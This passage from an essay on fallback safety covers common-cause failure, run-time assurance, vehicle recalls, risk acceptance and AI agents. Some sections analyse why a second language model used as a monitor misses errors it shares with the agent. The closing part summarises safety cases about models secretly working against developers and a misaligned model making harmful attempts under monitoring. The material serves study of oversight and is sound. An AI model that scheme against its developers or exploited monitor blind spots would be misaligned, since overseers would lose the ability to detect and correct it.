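With p at 1 in 100 and β at 10 per cent, the probability of joint failure is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. Because of the shared causes, this is more than ten times the probability given by simple multiplication.

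| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failure if each system fails 1 in 100 | Joint failure if each system fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 5,000 |

If the main system and the fallback failed independently, making both ten times as reliable would cut joint failures a hundredfold. When 10 per cent of each system's failures come from shared causes (β = 10 per cent), the same improvement cuts joint failures only about elevenfold, because shared causes account for nearly all of those that remain.

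People tend to guess β too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For equipment such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, they suggested values of 11 to 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in an earlier industry handbook, and warned that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. Their figures describe groups of similar parts on the same installation, so they probably overstate the share of failures that a car's main software would have in common with a quite different fallback. The figures also varied a lot, and some installations had no common-cause failures in certain groups.

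Engineers look for shared causes by checking what the systems have in common. In his lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several parts failed. If mud on the windscreen blocks both of a car's cameras, the mud is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that both cameras sit behind the same patch of glass. The coupling factors he lists include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. The failures needn't happen at the same moment. Damp air may ruin the gas detectors in a room one at a time over a long period, so regular checks could catch the first failure before the last detector fails.

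A backup can also depend on the main system through the rules for when its output is used. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one seemed healthier, but that computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded that warning unless both of the main computers had failed. The backup's warning therefore depended on the main system's assessment of its own health, even though the backup measured the fuel independently.

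### A backup that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is justified. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, which nobody thought could plausibly be faultless, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup does much less and uses hard-wired circuits instead of software, so it is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

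Let p be the probability that the main system fails on a demand, and q the probability that the backup contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The two can fail together only if the main system fails and the backup has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that a faulty backup fails every time the main system does. The probability of joint failure is then at most:

p × q

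The multiplication is valid because q, the probability that the backup has a fault, doesn't depend on the demand. A demand hard enough to make the main system fail can't introduce a fault into the backup. Two ordinary failure rates can't be multiplied this way, because a hard demand makes both failures more likely.

An assessor doesn't know p and q exactly, however, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If the main system fails a test because its makers misunderstood the reactor, whoever designed the backup may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts, along with ordinary shared causes, in a third number, C, so that the bound becomes approximately:

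C + p × q

In their example, p is 1 in 1,000, q is 1 in 100 and C is 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends the same figure as the limit for claims about common-cause faults. The total is 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. If the makers improved both p and q to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

Evidence for a low q differs from evidence for a low failure rate. The makers write a precise specification of what the backup must do and show that it captures the safety requirement. They then prove that the design meets the specification, and run tests that find no failures. If a test finds even one failure, the claim no longer holds and they have to replace the backup. Simplicity matters because people can check every state of a small design, and because a short specification leaves less room for mistakes.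 *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024), which models the safety controller of an underwater vehicle, adds that a proof about a model is never enough by itself, because the makers also have to show that the real machine matches the model.

The weak point is that q remains a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, but concede that nobody has experience of assessing them. A rough check is to count how many earlier backups, built and verified in the same way, later turned out to have a fault. If 3 out of 200 did, a q of 1 in 10,000 is hard to defend. The argument also leaves out physical breakdowns. A faultless emergency-stop program can't stop a car with a burst brake line, so the makers have to add the probability of such failures separately.

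### Switching while a safe action remains

The backup for a moving vehicle has to steer and brake, while a reactor's backup only has to shut it down. For vehicles, engineers often use a kind of run-time assurance called Simplex. A complex controller drives or flies the vehicle, and a monitor switches to a simple backup controller if the vehicle gets close to an unsafe state. The makers verify the monitor and the backup, but not the complex controller. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

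Auto GCAS, which stops a pilot from flying into the ground, works on the same principle with a human as the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016 and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The forces that knocked out the pilot did not affect the software, which rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

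A monitor that checks only whether the vehicle is safe at the moment will switch to the backup too late. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can stop it in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a better test, which predicts what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the backup then took over permanently. If the vehicle would stay safe, the complex controller may continue. Otherwise the monitor has to switch now, while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe.

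Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 30 metres a second, with a monitor that checks ten times a second. If the car holds its speed, it covers 3 metres between checks. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes another 75 metres (30² / 12), so the monitor has to switch to braking while the lorry is at least 78 metres away. If a wet road halves the deceleration, that distance rises to 153 metres. A monitor that assumes a dry road will then switch far too late, even if its makers verified the code carefully.

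*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup both run correctly. They also need correct data. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers made it check the systems it relies on and stay off if one has failed. A single navigation fault can therefore remove the protection.

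A monitor that works as specified can still do harm if the specification is a poor guide to the danger. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had reset the aircraft's data system because it was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of a fault, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a high chance of perfection is worth little in such a monitor. How well a measurement matches the danger varies from case to case, so engineers have to treat mismatches as a failure rate, and hard cases can then make the main system and the monitor fail together.

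The design is especially useful for systems that use machine learning, because verifying the backup gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers needn't repeat the work when the main controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, because nobody can completely specify or analyse how those models behave. Zhong and colleagues likewise let a learned model rank a robot's possible actions but not overrule the software that rejects unsafe ones. Their guarantee covers only what that software represents, which excludes unexpected loads and objects in a sensor's blind spot.

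### An agent that has to stop itself

An AI agent that decides for itself when to fall back uses the same model to do the work and to check it. If it reads 03/04/2025 as 3 April when the customer meant 4 March, it writes a valid but wrong date and does not fall back. For errors of this kind, the fallback fails almost every time the main system does (β is close to 1), so a failure rate of 1 in 100 stays at about 1 in 100.

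An agent's own judgement is more useful when the problem is outside the model. A locked database, for example, doesn't impair the agent's ability to read the error message, so the main system and the fallback are less likely to fail together. Developers should be careful about treating outside software as a separate safeguard if it halts the agent only when the agent reports a problem, because it depends on the agent much as the A340's fuel warning depended on the main computers.

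### Asking a second model

Another option is to have a different company's model watch the agent and trigger the fallback. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that models from different companies often do.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. The average was 42 per cent among the 349 models, where random choice would give 13 per cent, and 60 per cent among the 71, where it would give 33 per cent.

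Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. A weaker model from the same developer may therefore repeat the mistake that led the software to switch to it. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A developer who pairs two leading models may therefore find that they fail together, and today's models may well overlap more than those in the study. A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

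Two studies found that different language models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent. Weaker models outvoting the best one may explain some of that gap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising events make some correlation unavoidable in forecasting, but this applies to human forecasters too.

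These figures come from exam questions and forecasts, so none of them is a β for an agent and its monitor. They allow a rough calculation for a monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's. Such a monitor misses an error only when it makes the same one. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent in 60 per cent of those cases, it misses 30 per cent of the agent's errors. An agent that errs once in 100 tasks would then make an undetected error about once in 330 tasks. If the two gave the same wrong answer in 87 per cent of those cases, it would be about once in 230.

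A monitor that only judges the agent's answer can also miss mistakes that it shares with the agent. When Kim and colleagues marked models' answers against those of a judge model, models less accurate than the judge got marks that were too high, because the judge counted shared mistakes as correct.

Unless the agent and monitor fail independently, a developer has to test the monitor on the agent's own errors, not on a general set of bad examples. If the monitor catches 300 of these errors without a miss, the rule of three supports a miss rate below 1 per cent. But an agent that errs once in 100 tasks has to do about 30,000 tasks to produce 300 errors, so testing the two separately takes as many tasks as testing them together from the start.

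Giving the monitor different information from the agent should help more than using a model from a different developer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about vehicles, where duplicating a learned component leaves its design faults in place, while using different algorithms or sensors reduces the overlap in failures. In the case of the ambiguous dates, if both models see only the date, they can misread it for the same reason. The monitor could also see the customer's country and the old database's settings, but not the agent's explanation of why it chose 3 April.

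### Leaving the fallback to ordinary software

Permission limits, timeouts and snapshots don't depend on understanding a customer's record, so a confusing note in the record can't make them fail. They can also be very simple. A gate that refuses to delete an old record until the new database holds a matching one might be 50 lines long, and its developers can reasonably hope to prove that it has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby's argument requires a fallback like this. The argument doesn't work for a second language model, because nobody can credibly claim that one is free of faults.

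The developers still have to look for whatever the safeguard shares with the agent:

| Safeguard | How it could fail along with the agent | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | The agent's account can change its own permissions | Give that right to a different account |
| Timeout | The timer runs on the agent's server, and both freeze | Run the timer on another machine |
| Snapshot | The agent deletes it, or it already contains the agent's errors | Keep several, where the agent can't write |
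| Gate on deletions | One engineer wrote the gate and the agent's instructions, and forgot the same thing in both | Have somebody else list what could go wrong |

Using the agent's own model to write the gate is also a coupling factor, since the model may misinterpret the task in the same way when it writes the gate and when it acts as the agent.

These shared causes can easily matter more than the quality of the code. Suppose the agent tries to delete an uncopied record in one batch out of 100, and the chance that the gate has a fault, q, is also 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000. If C is 1 in 1,000 because a single engineer designed everything in a hurry, adding it brings the total to about 1 in 900. A formal proof that cut q tenfold would improve this only to about 1 in 990. Asking a colleague to review the design might help far more, and would certainly take less work.

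The Simplex rule about switching in time also applies here. Before each action, software can check whether the company could still restore its data if the agent took that step and then stopped. For example, it would block the agent from deleting the last good snapshot or starting a batch too large to undo in the time available. Sending an email always fails this check, so a person has to approve it first.

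The usual design requires the backup to be verified in advance, but nobody can do this if the backup is a weaker model. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) shows a possible way around this for physical systems, by replacing advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs. An agent's developers could do the same by putting the weaker model behind the same gate as the stronger one, so that the safety argument depends on the gate.

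Limits of this kind are often only loosely related to the harm they are meant to prevent, as on Flight 903. A cap of 100 deletions an hour allows 99 wrong ones and blocks a legitimate clear-out of 101. Even if the code counts deletions perfectly, the developers still have to measure how often the cap misses real mistakes. That figure is an ordinary failure rate, and the p × q bound doesn't apply to it. The deletion gate is better because it checks whether a copy exists, which is almost exactly what matters.

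Ordinary software can flag a date like 03/04/2025 as ambiguous, because both numbers are 12 or below and they differ. It can then hold the record back for an engineer, who can find out which date the customer meant. Other mistakes are harder to check for, such as a summary that wrongly reports no discrepancies in the records. A second model may be the only automatic check for those, and the safety case should then use that model's miss rate as measured on the agent's own errors.

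## Accepting the remaining risk and checking it in service

A manufacturer may know how often its fallback fails, including from shared causes, without knowing whether that rate is acceptable. The illustrative car causes 2.1 harms per million hours, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that. Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already made this decision, but they explain why it is difficult. People may tolerate a different level of risk from a machine than from a person doing the same work, so comparing the two may not be enough to decide whether the machine's risk is acceptable. Autonomy also brings new risks, which somebody has to weigh against its benefits.

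### Four tests for the same fallback

British safety law generally requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that a company may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Supporters like this test because companies have to keep reducing risk even when it is already low. The makers of a very safe car, for example, still have to add any cheap safety improvement they know about.

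French railway engineers use a different test, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The public already lives with the old level of risk, so nobody has to work out from scratch how much is tolerable. Designers can also make up for a weaker fallback with better brakes.

The risk from driverless cars is usually compared with the risk from human drivers. A German government ethics commission wrote in 2017 that the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition engineers call a positive risk balance. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so supporters of this test argue that delaying a safer car leads to more deaths.

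Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft UN rules, explains that the safety case must show that any residual risk is below an "unreasonable risk" threshold. International car safety standards define an unreasonable risk as one that society's moral standards make unacceptable in the circumstances, so the threshold isn't a number. Assessors can therefore consider who gets hurt and how, as well as how many, but they may reach different answers.

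A fallback can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the company's previous model had a backup steering motor, so it could reach the hard shoulder more often after a fault. Its chance of harm during a fallback, r, was 0.0007 instead of 0.001, and it caused 1.8 harms per million hours in total. The company left the motor out of the new model to save £10 million a year. The company's cars drive 10 million hours a year, on roads where human drivers cause 4 harms per million hours.

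| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced as far as reasonably practicable | £10 million a year against three harms prevented | Probably fails |
| No worse than the system replaced | 2.1 against 1.8 | Fails |
| Better on balance than human drivers | 2.1 against 4 | Passes |
| Free of unreasonable risk | No fixed number | Depends on the assessor |

If the company values each harm prevented at £2 million, the motor is worth £6 million a year and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But its £10 million cost is less than twice that benefit, which is hardly a gross disproportion.

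The comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers the company chooses. The figure of 4 harms per million hours includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers might cause only 2, in which case the new model would fail the comparison. UNECE's benchmark of a competent human is closer to the sober, attentive group.

Conversely, a company that runs robotaxis in a city with months of snow may have done everything practicable to improve the fallback and still cause more accidents than local drivers, who are used to driving in snow.

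### A good average and a broken rule

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, object to treating safety as a matter of averages. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) summarises Koopman and Widen's proposal to define safety as meeting a set of constraints instead of as reducing risk. One constraint will usually be that the ordinary risk is low enough. Others can cover legal duties, ethics and risks to society, and a system whose ordinary risk is low enough must still meet them.

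Their example is the many occasions when robotaxis have obstructed emergency services. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may endanger nobody in or near it, but it could harm someone in a burning house a mile away. A fallback can easily cause this kind of harm because it usually ends with a stationary car.

An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers kill 70 people in vehicles and 30 pedestrians over a few years, and robotaxis doing the same driving would kill 15 people in vehicles and 45 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60, so the robotaxis pass the comparison with human drivers, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. A fallback that brakes hard in its lane shifts risk similarly on a smaller scale, since the passenger is belted in and much of the risk falls on a motorcyclist behind.

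One reply is that constraints can lead to deaths too. If a regulator keeps those robotaxis off the road because they endanger pedestrians, 40 more people die, and nobody will be able to identify most of them afterwards. Another is that no machine meets a constraint every time, so somebody has to decide how many breaches to tolerate, which is again a decision about risk. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who adopt the constraint view for all complex systems, accept that makers can never be certain that a system meets its specification, and treat that uncertainty as the source of risk.

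The second reply is right, but it doesn't justify using a single average. A regulator can set a separate limit for each kind of breach and each group of people, so that fewer deaths inside vehicles can't offset more deaths outside them. The risk norm that Gyllenhammar and colleagues propose already sets a separate limit for each kind of loss, and it could be divided further by who suffers the loss. The first reply is harder to answer. I think it justifies some flexibility in the limits, particularly where the benefit is large and well established, but it would justify almost anything if a company could use it for every breach.

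Regulators already mix the two approaches. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain proposed guidance in April 2026 on the UN rules' requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes regulations that require driverless vehicles to stay out of an area that officials have closed because of a public safety issue, and to leave if they are already inside. A company that breaks this rule risks permit restrictions or suspension, however few crashes its cars have. The rule also limits what counts as a good fallback, because a car that can only stop where it is can't leave the area.

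### Accepting a risk for somebody else

Hawkins and colleagues ask makers to keep a record of acceptable risks. This record matters because the people who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it. The company's directors accept the risk of the missing steering motor, and a regulator may accept it on the public's behalf. Passengers have at least chosen to get in the car, but a driver who runs into the back of it when it stops hasn't agreed to the risk, and neither has a patient waiting for an ambulance that is stuck behind it.

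A safety case can list the groups that a fallback puts at risk, estimate each group's risk with and without the car, and name whoever accepted that risk on the group's behalf, since it isn't possible to get consent from everyone on a motorway. In the steering example, this information would show that the company saves £10 million and that most of the extra harm falls on people in other vehicles.

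### Indicators tied to claims

The York guide covers only work done before a system goes into use, not how to check these judgements afterwards. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the product's whole life. One way to keep such a case up to date is to give each important claim a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a limit. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim no longer holds as written, even if nobody has been hurt.

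For the illustrative car, some indicators might be:

| Claim | What the company measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises 99 per cent of demands | Missed demands | 10 per million hours |
| Needless fallbacks are rare | Fallbacks with no good reason | 1,000 per million hours |
| The car usually reaches the hard shoulder | Share of motorway stops that end in a lane | 10 per cent |
| A crew clears the car quickly | Time from the stop to its removal | 40 minutes |
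| The car stays out of closed lanes | Entries into closed lanes | None |

The fourth claim concerns an assumption about the car's surroundings. McGeorge and Glomsrud would write this as a contract, in which each part of a system guarantees something if certain assumptions hold. They recommend asking whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption is true, and whether an assumption could be false. The makers can answer much of the first question before launch, but they need to keep checking the second for as long as the cars are in use, because a recovery firm may lay off half its crews without telling the people who wrote the safety case.

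The number of times the car uses its fallback is the easiest thing to count, but it is easy to misread because a lower count can mean that the car is missing more demands. In a million hours, the illustrative car falls back 1,990 times, 990 for good reason and 1,000 needlessly. Suppose a software update makes it recognise only half of its demands. It now falls back 1,500 times, about a quarter fewer, and passengers have fewer interrupted trips. But it misses 500 demands instead of 10, and the total harm rises from 2.1 to about 51 per million hours.

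Missed demands are much harder to count, because the car logs nothing when it fails to detect a problem. If a fleet drives 100,000 hours a month and staff watch a random 1 per cent of the recordings, they will find a missed demand about once every eight years. The company has to search where misses are more likely, such as in recordings of hard braking, in reports from police and road crews, and at places where other cars in the fleet did fall back.

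Even if the company finds every miss, it needs time to tell whether the cars have become less safe or the extra misses are due to chance. At the claimed rate, the fleet misses one demand a month on average. If misses follow a Poisson distribution, chance alone will produce four or more in about 2 per cent of months, so four is a sensible threshold for an alarm. If an update triples the real rate to three a month, the company has a 35 per cent chance of reaching four in any one month, and will take almost three months on average to notice. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but raise more false alarms. For rare and serious breaches, such as driving into a lane where people are working, the company should act on the first one.

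### What the UN rules require manufacturers to report

The UN rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These include a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one.

As SAE noted on 26 April 2026, this item doesn't cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the same paper also noted that the text doesn't require a report when the vehicle comes into conflict with other road users on the way there. If a car cut across a motorcyclist who just managed to brake in time, its manufacturer wouldn't have to report a failure. If another vehicle later hit a badly parked car, the manufacturer might have to report the crash under a different item, but that report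 would come too late to serve as a warning.

These gaps match the two parts of the risk of a stop. Reports of near misses on the way to a stop help a regulator estimate a, the chance of harm before the car stops, and reports of bad stopping places help it estimate b, the risk for each minute the car stands there. A regulator that receives only reports of failures to stop learns little about either. Manufacturers can record near misses and bad stopping places themselves, and a good safety case would need those records anyway.

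According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE also proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. The factors listed in the guidance would be examples to consider. This is sensible up to a point, since one odd stop doesn't necessarily mean that a car is defective. But the manufacturer will presumably produce the first such analysis, and it has reasons to prefer a reassuring answer.

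The rules also have the usual problem with sensitive triggers. In May, associations of vehicle makers and suppliers told the drafters that sudden braking is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for storing a lorry's data over several months. The drafters have listed in-service monitoring and reporting among the provisions to amend or improve, and have asked for three more years to work on this and other topics.

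### How events overturned Waymo's claims

In April and May 2026, incidents contradicted the claim that Waymo's robotaxis would stay out of closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account of the April events. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into construction zones. Waymo's safety committee began a review the next day and restricted freeway driving until it had countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. The committee met again the next day and imposed new restrictions.

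The report says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, the car sees the cones but makes a bad choice by driving between them to avoid another danger. On 8 June the company decided to recall the software on all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

The company began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and finished the updates by 29 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one, and the company arranged for more help from remote staff if a car entered one. Slowing down is a fallback, but like the main system, it depends on recognising the zone. A car that doesn't recognise the zone before entering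 may not recognise it once inside either, and then it won't slow down.

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a federal notice that records at least eight entries between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but on 9 November three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

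*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next day a Waymo car tried to overtake police running a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they cut it off. In a rolling roadblock, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, officers weave across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic while others clear the road ahead. Most drivers seeing this for the first time would slow down and stay behind the police car.

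On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department stressed that the cars had entered another construction zone despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. Waymo has to provide enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, but plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car.

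Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, which Rivers says appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned junctions where officers direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed.

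The 11 autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries, and Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's claim could well be true and California's decision also right, because the company and the department apply different tests. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers across all its driving, while the department enforced something closer to a constraint. The people at risk were road workers, who gain nothing from a robotaxi's good record elsewhere.

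Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence that such entries are harmless. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record is compatible with a chance of collision as high as 24 per cent per entry. The real chance is probably far lower, since the cars are good at avoiding obstacles, but eleven entries are too few to show that.

It is also unclear from the numbers whether the June software helped. The first recall lists 13 entries over about five and a half weeks, and the second lists 11 over a similar period. An outsider can't compare them without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed in each period. The entries also cluster, with five, seven and three on single days, presumably because every car runs the same software and several met the same kind of closure. After the first car drives into a closed lane, the company could keep the rest of the fleet away from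 that stretch until somebody has looked at the recording.

Waymo's monitoring worked quickly in the spring, when its committee met within a day of each cluster, but the evidence that the remedy worked was weak. A repair creates a new claim, which the company needs to support with new tests, including tests on closures unlike the ones that caused the recall. Another Waymo remedy, for passing school buses, is also in question. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop nearly 3,000 Waymo cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the remedy.

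An earlier recall involved a different part of the argument. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. The car recognised the flood but its fallback was inadequate, so a better flood detector would have made no difference. Keeping cars off such roads, as Waymo has now done with freeways, addresses both kinds of failure by removing the need to detect and respond to floods there. Waymo loses business as a result, but it needs little more than a map to show that its cars avoid those roads.

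### How AI developers accept risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out when each developer will accept the risk of a new model. All three rely heavily on capability thresholds. For example, if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it. Anthropic also writes risk reports describing the dangers, its safeguards and its judgement of the remaining risk.

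A capability threshold is a limit on what a model could do, and gives little guidance on how often its fallback may fail. The frameworks also focus on catastrophes. An agent that destroys a company's 40,000 customer records once in every 100 migrations would be unacceptable for that job, but it could stay below every threshold because the loss isn't harm on a catastrophic scale.

Developers sometimes also compare their risk with other companies'. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The French railway test is also comparative, but it compares each new train with the railway's own last one, so the railway should get steadily safer. A developer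 may get less safe if it compares itself with a careless competitor.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to a general acceptance rule. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to defining measurable risk tiers, explaining how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin, and not going ahead if the risk is too high. They also commit to reporting serious incidents and, in many cases, to using independent outside evaluators. But each developer writes its own criteria. The code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, just as the UN rules don't put a number on "unreasonable".

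None of these documents appears to set a criterion for fallback behaviour, such as the largest acceptable share of cases in which an agent carries on when it should have stopped. The EU code mentions training a model to refuse certain requests as one possible safeguard, but doesn't specify how reliably the model has to refuse. Without such criteria, outside assessors can measure how often an agent fails to stop and tell the developer and the public that the figure looks bad, but they can't say that the agent has failed to meet a standard.

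A company that uses an agent can set its own criterion in the meantime. Suppose its engineers lose or corrupt 20 records when they move 40,000 by hand, and the agent loses or corrupts eight on average. The agent makes fewer errors overall, but if the engineers can restore all 20 records from a copy and the agent permanently deletes two of its eight, the customers whose records are deleted are worse off, and they had no say in the decision. The company could therefore limit the total number of errors and set a much stricter limit on irreversible ones.

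Checking those limits in service should be easier than for a car, because software can log every tool call and compare the two databases after each batch. The company also needs to look beyond the cases in which the agent stopped or asked for help. Anthropic had to search old transcripts to learn how far its models had gone in the 2026 cybersecurity tests. For the migration, somebody could check a few hundred finished records a week against the customers' original forms, starting with the ambiguous dates. If the company switches models and the agent then asks half as many questions, that check will help the company tell whether the agent has got better at reading dates or has stopped noticing the ambiguous ones.

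## A worked argument for a coding agent

Researchers and AI companies have proposed or published safety cases for frontier AI since 2024. Most are arguments that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and few cover what an agent does when it can't finish a task safely.

### What safety cases for frontier AI have argued

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace much of this work to two proposals from 2024. Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. They focused on catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues wanted an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way, and admitted that nobody yet knew what one would look like for frontier AI. Both groups cited the use of safety cases in other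 industries. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then based templates on the first proposal, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers, because this would take both expert stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and the model lacked at least one of them. Such an argument doesn't need a fallback, because it concludes that the model can't cause the harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case didn't define severe harm, and that reviewers would have needed to know how long the case was meant to stay valid.

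Anthropic has published several cases about its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that a model's own actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) set out its case as numbered claims. The nonprofit evaluator METR found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that this section didn't adequately support its conclusion.

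The August 2026 edition comes closer to a claim about fallbacks. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many would happen where the company monitors, and that staff would notice at least one and limit the harm. This argument covers reversible harm, and Anthropic makes a separate claim about irreversible harm. The fallback is people stopping the model, and the argument doesn't depend on the model stopping itself. Anthropic now rates the risk as low instead of very low because the cybersecurity incidents made the company less certain.

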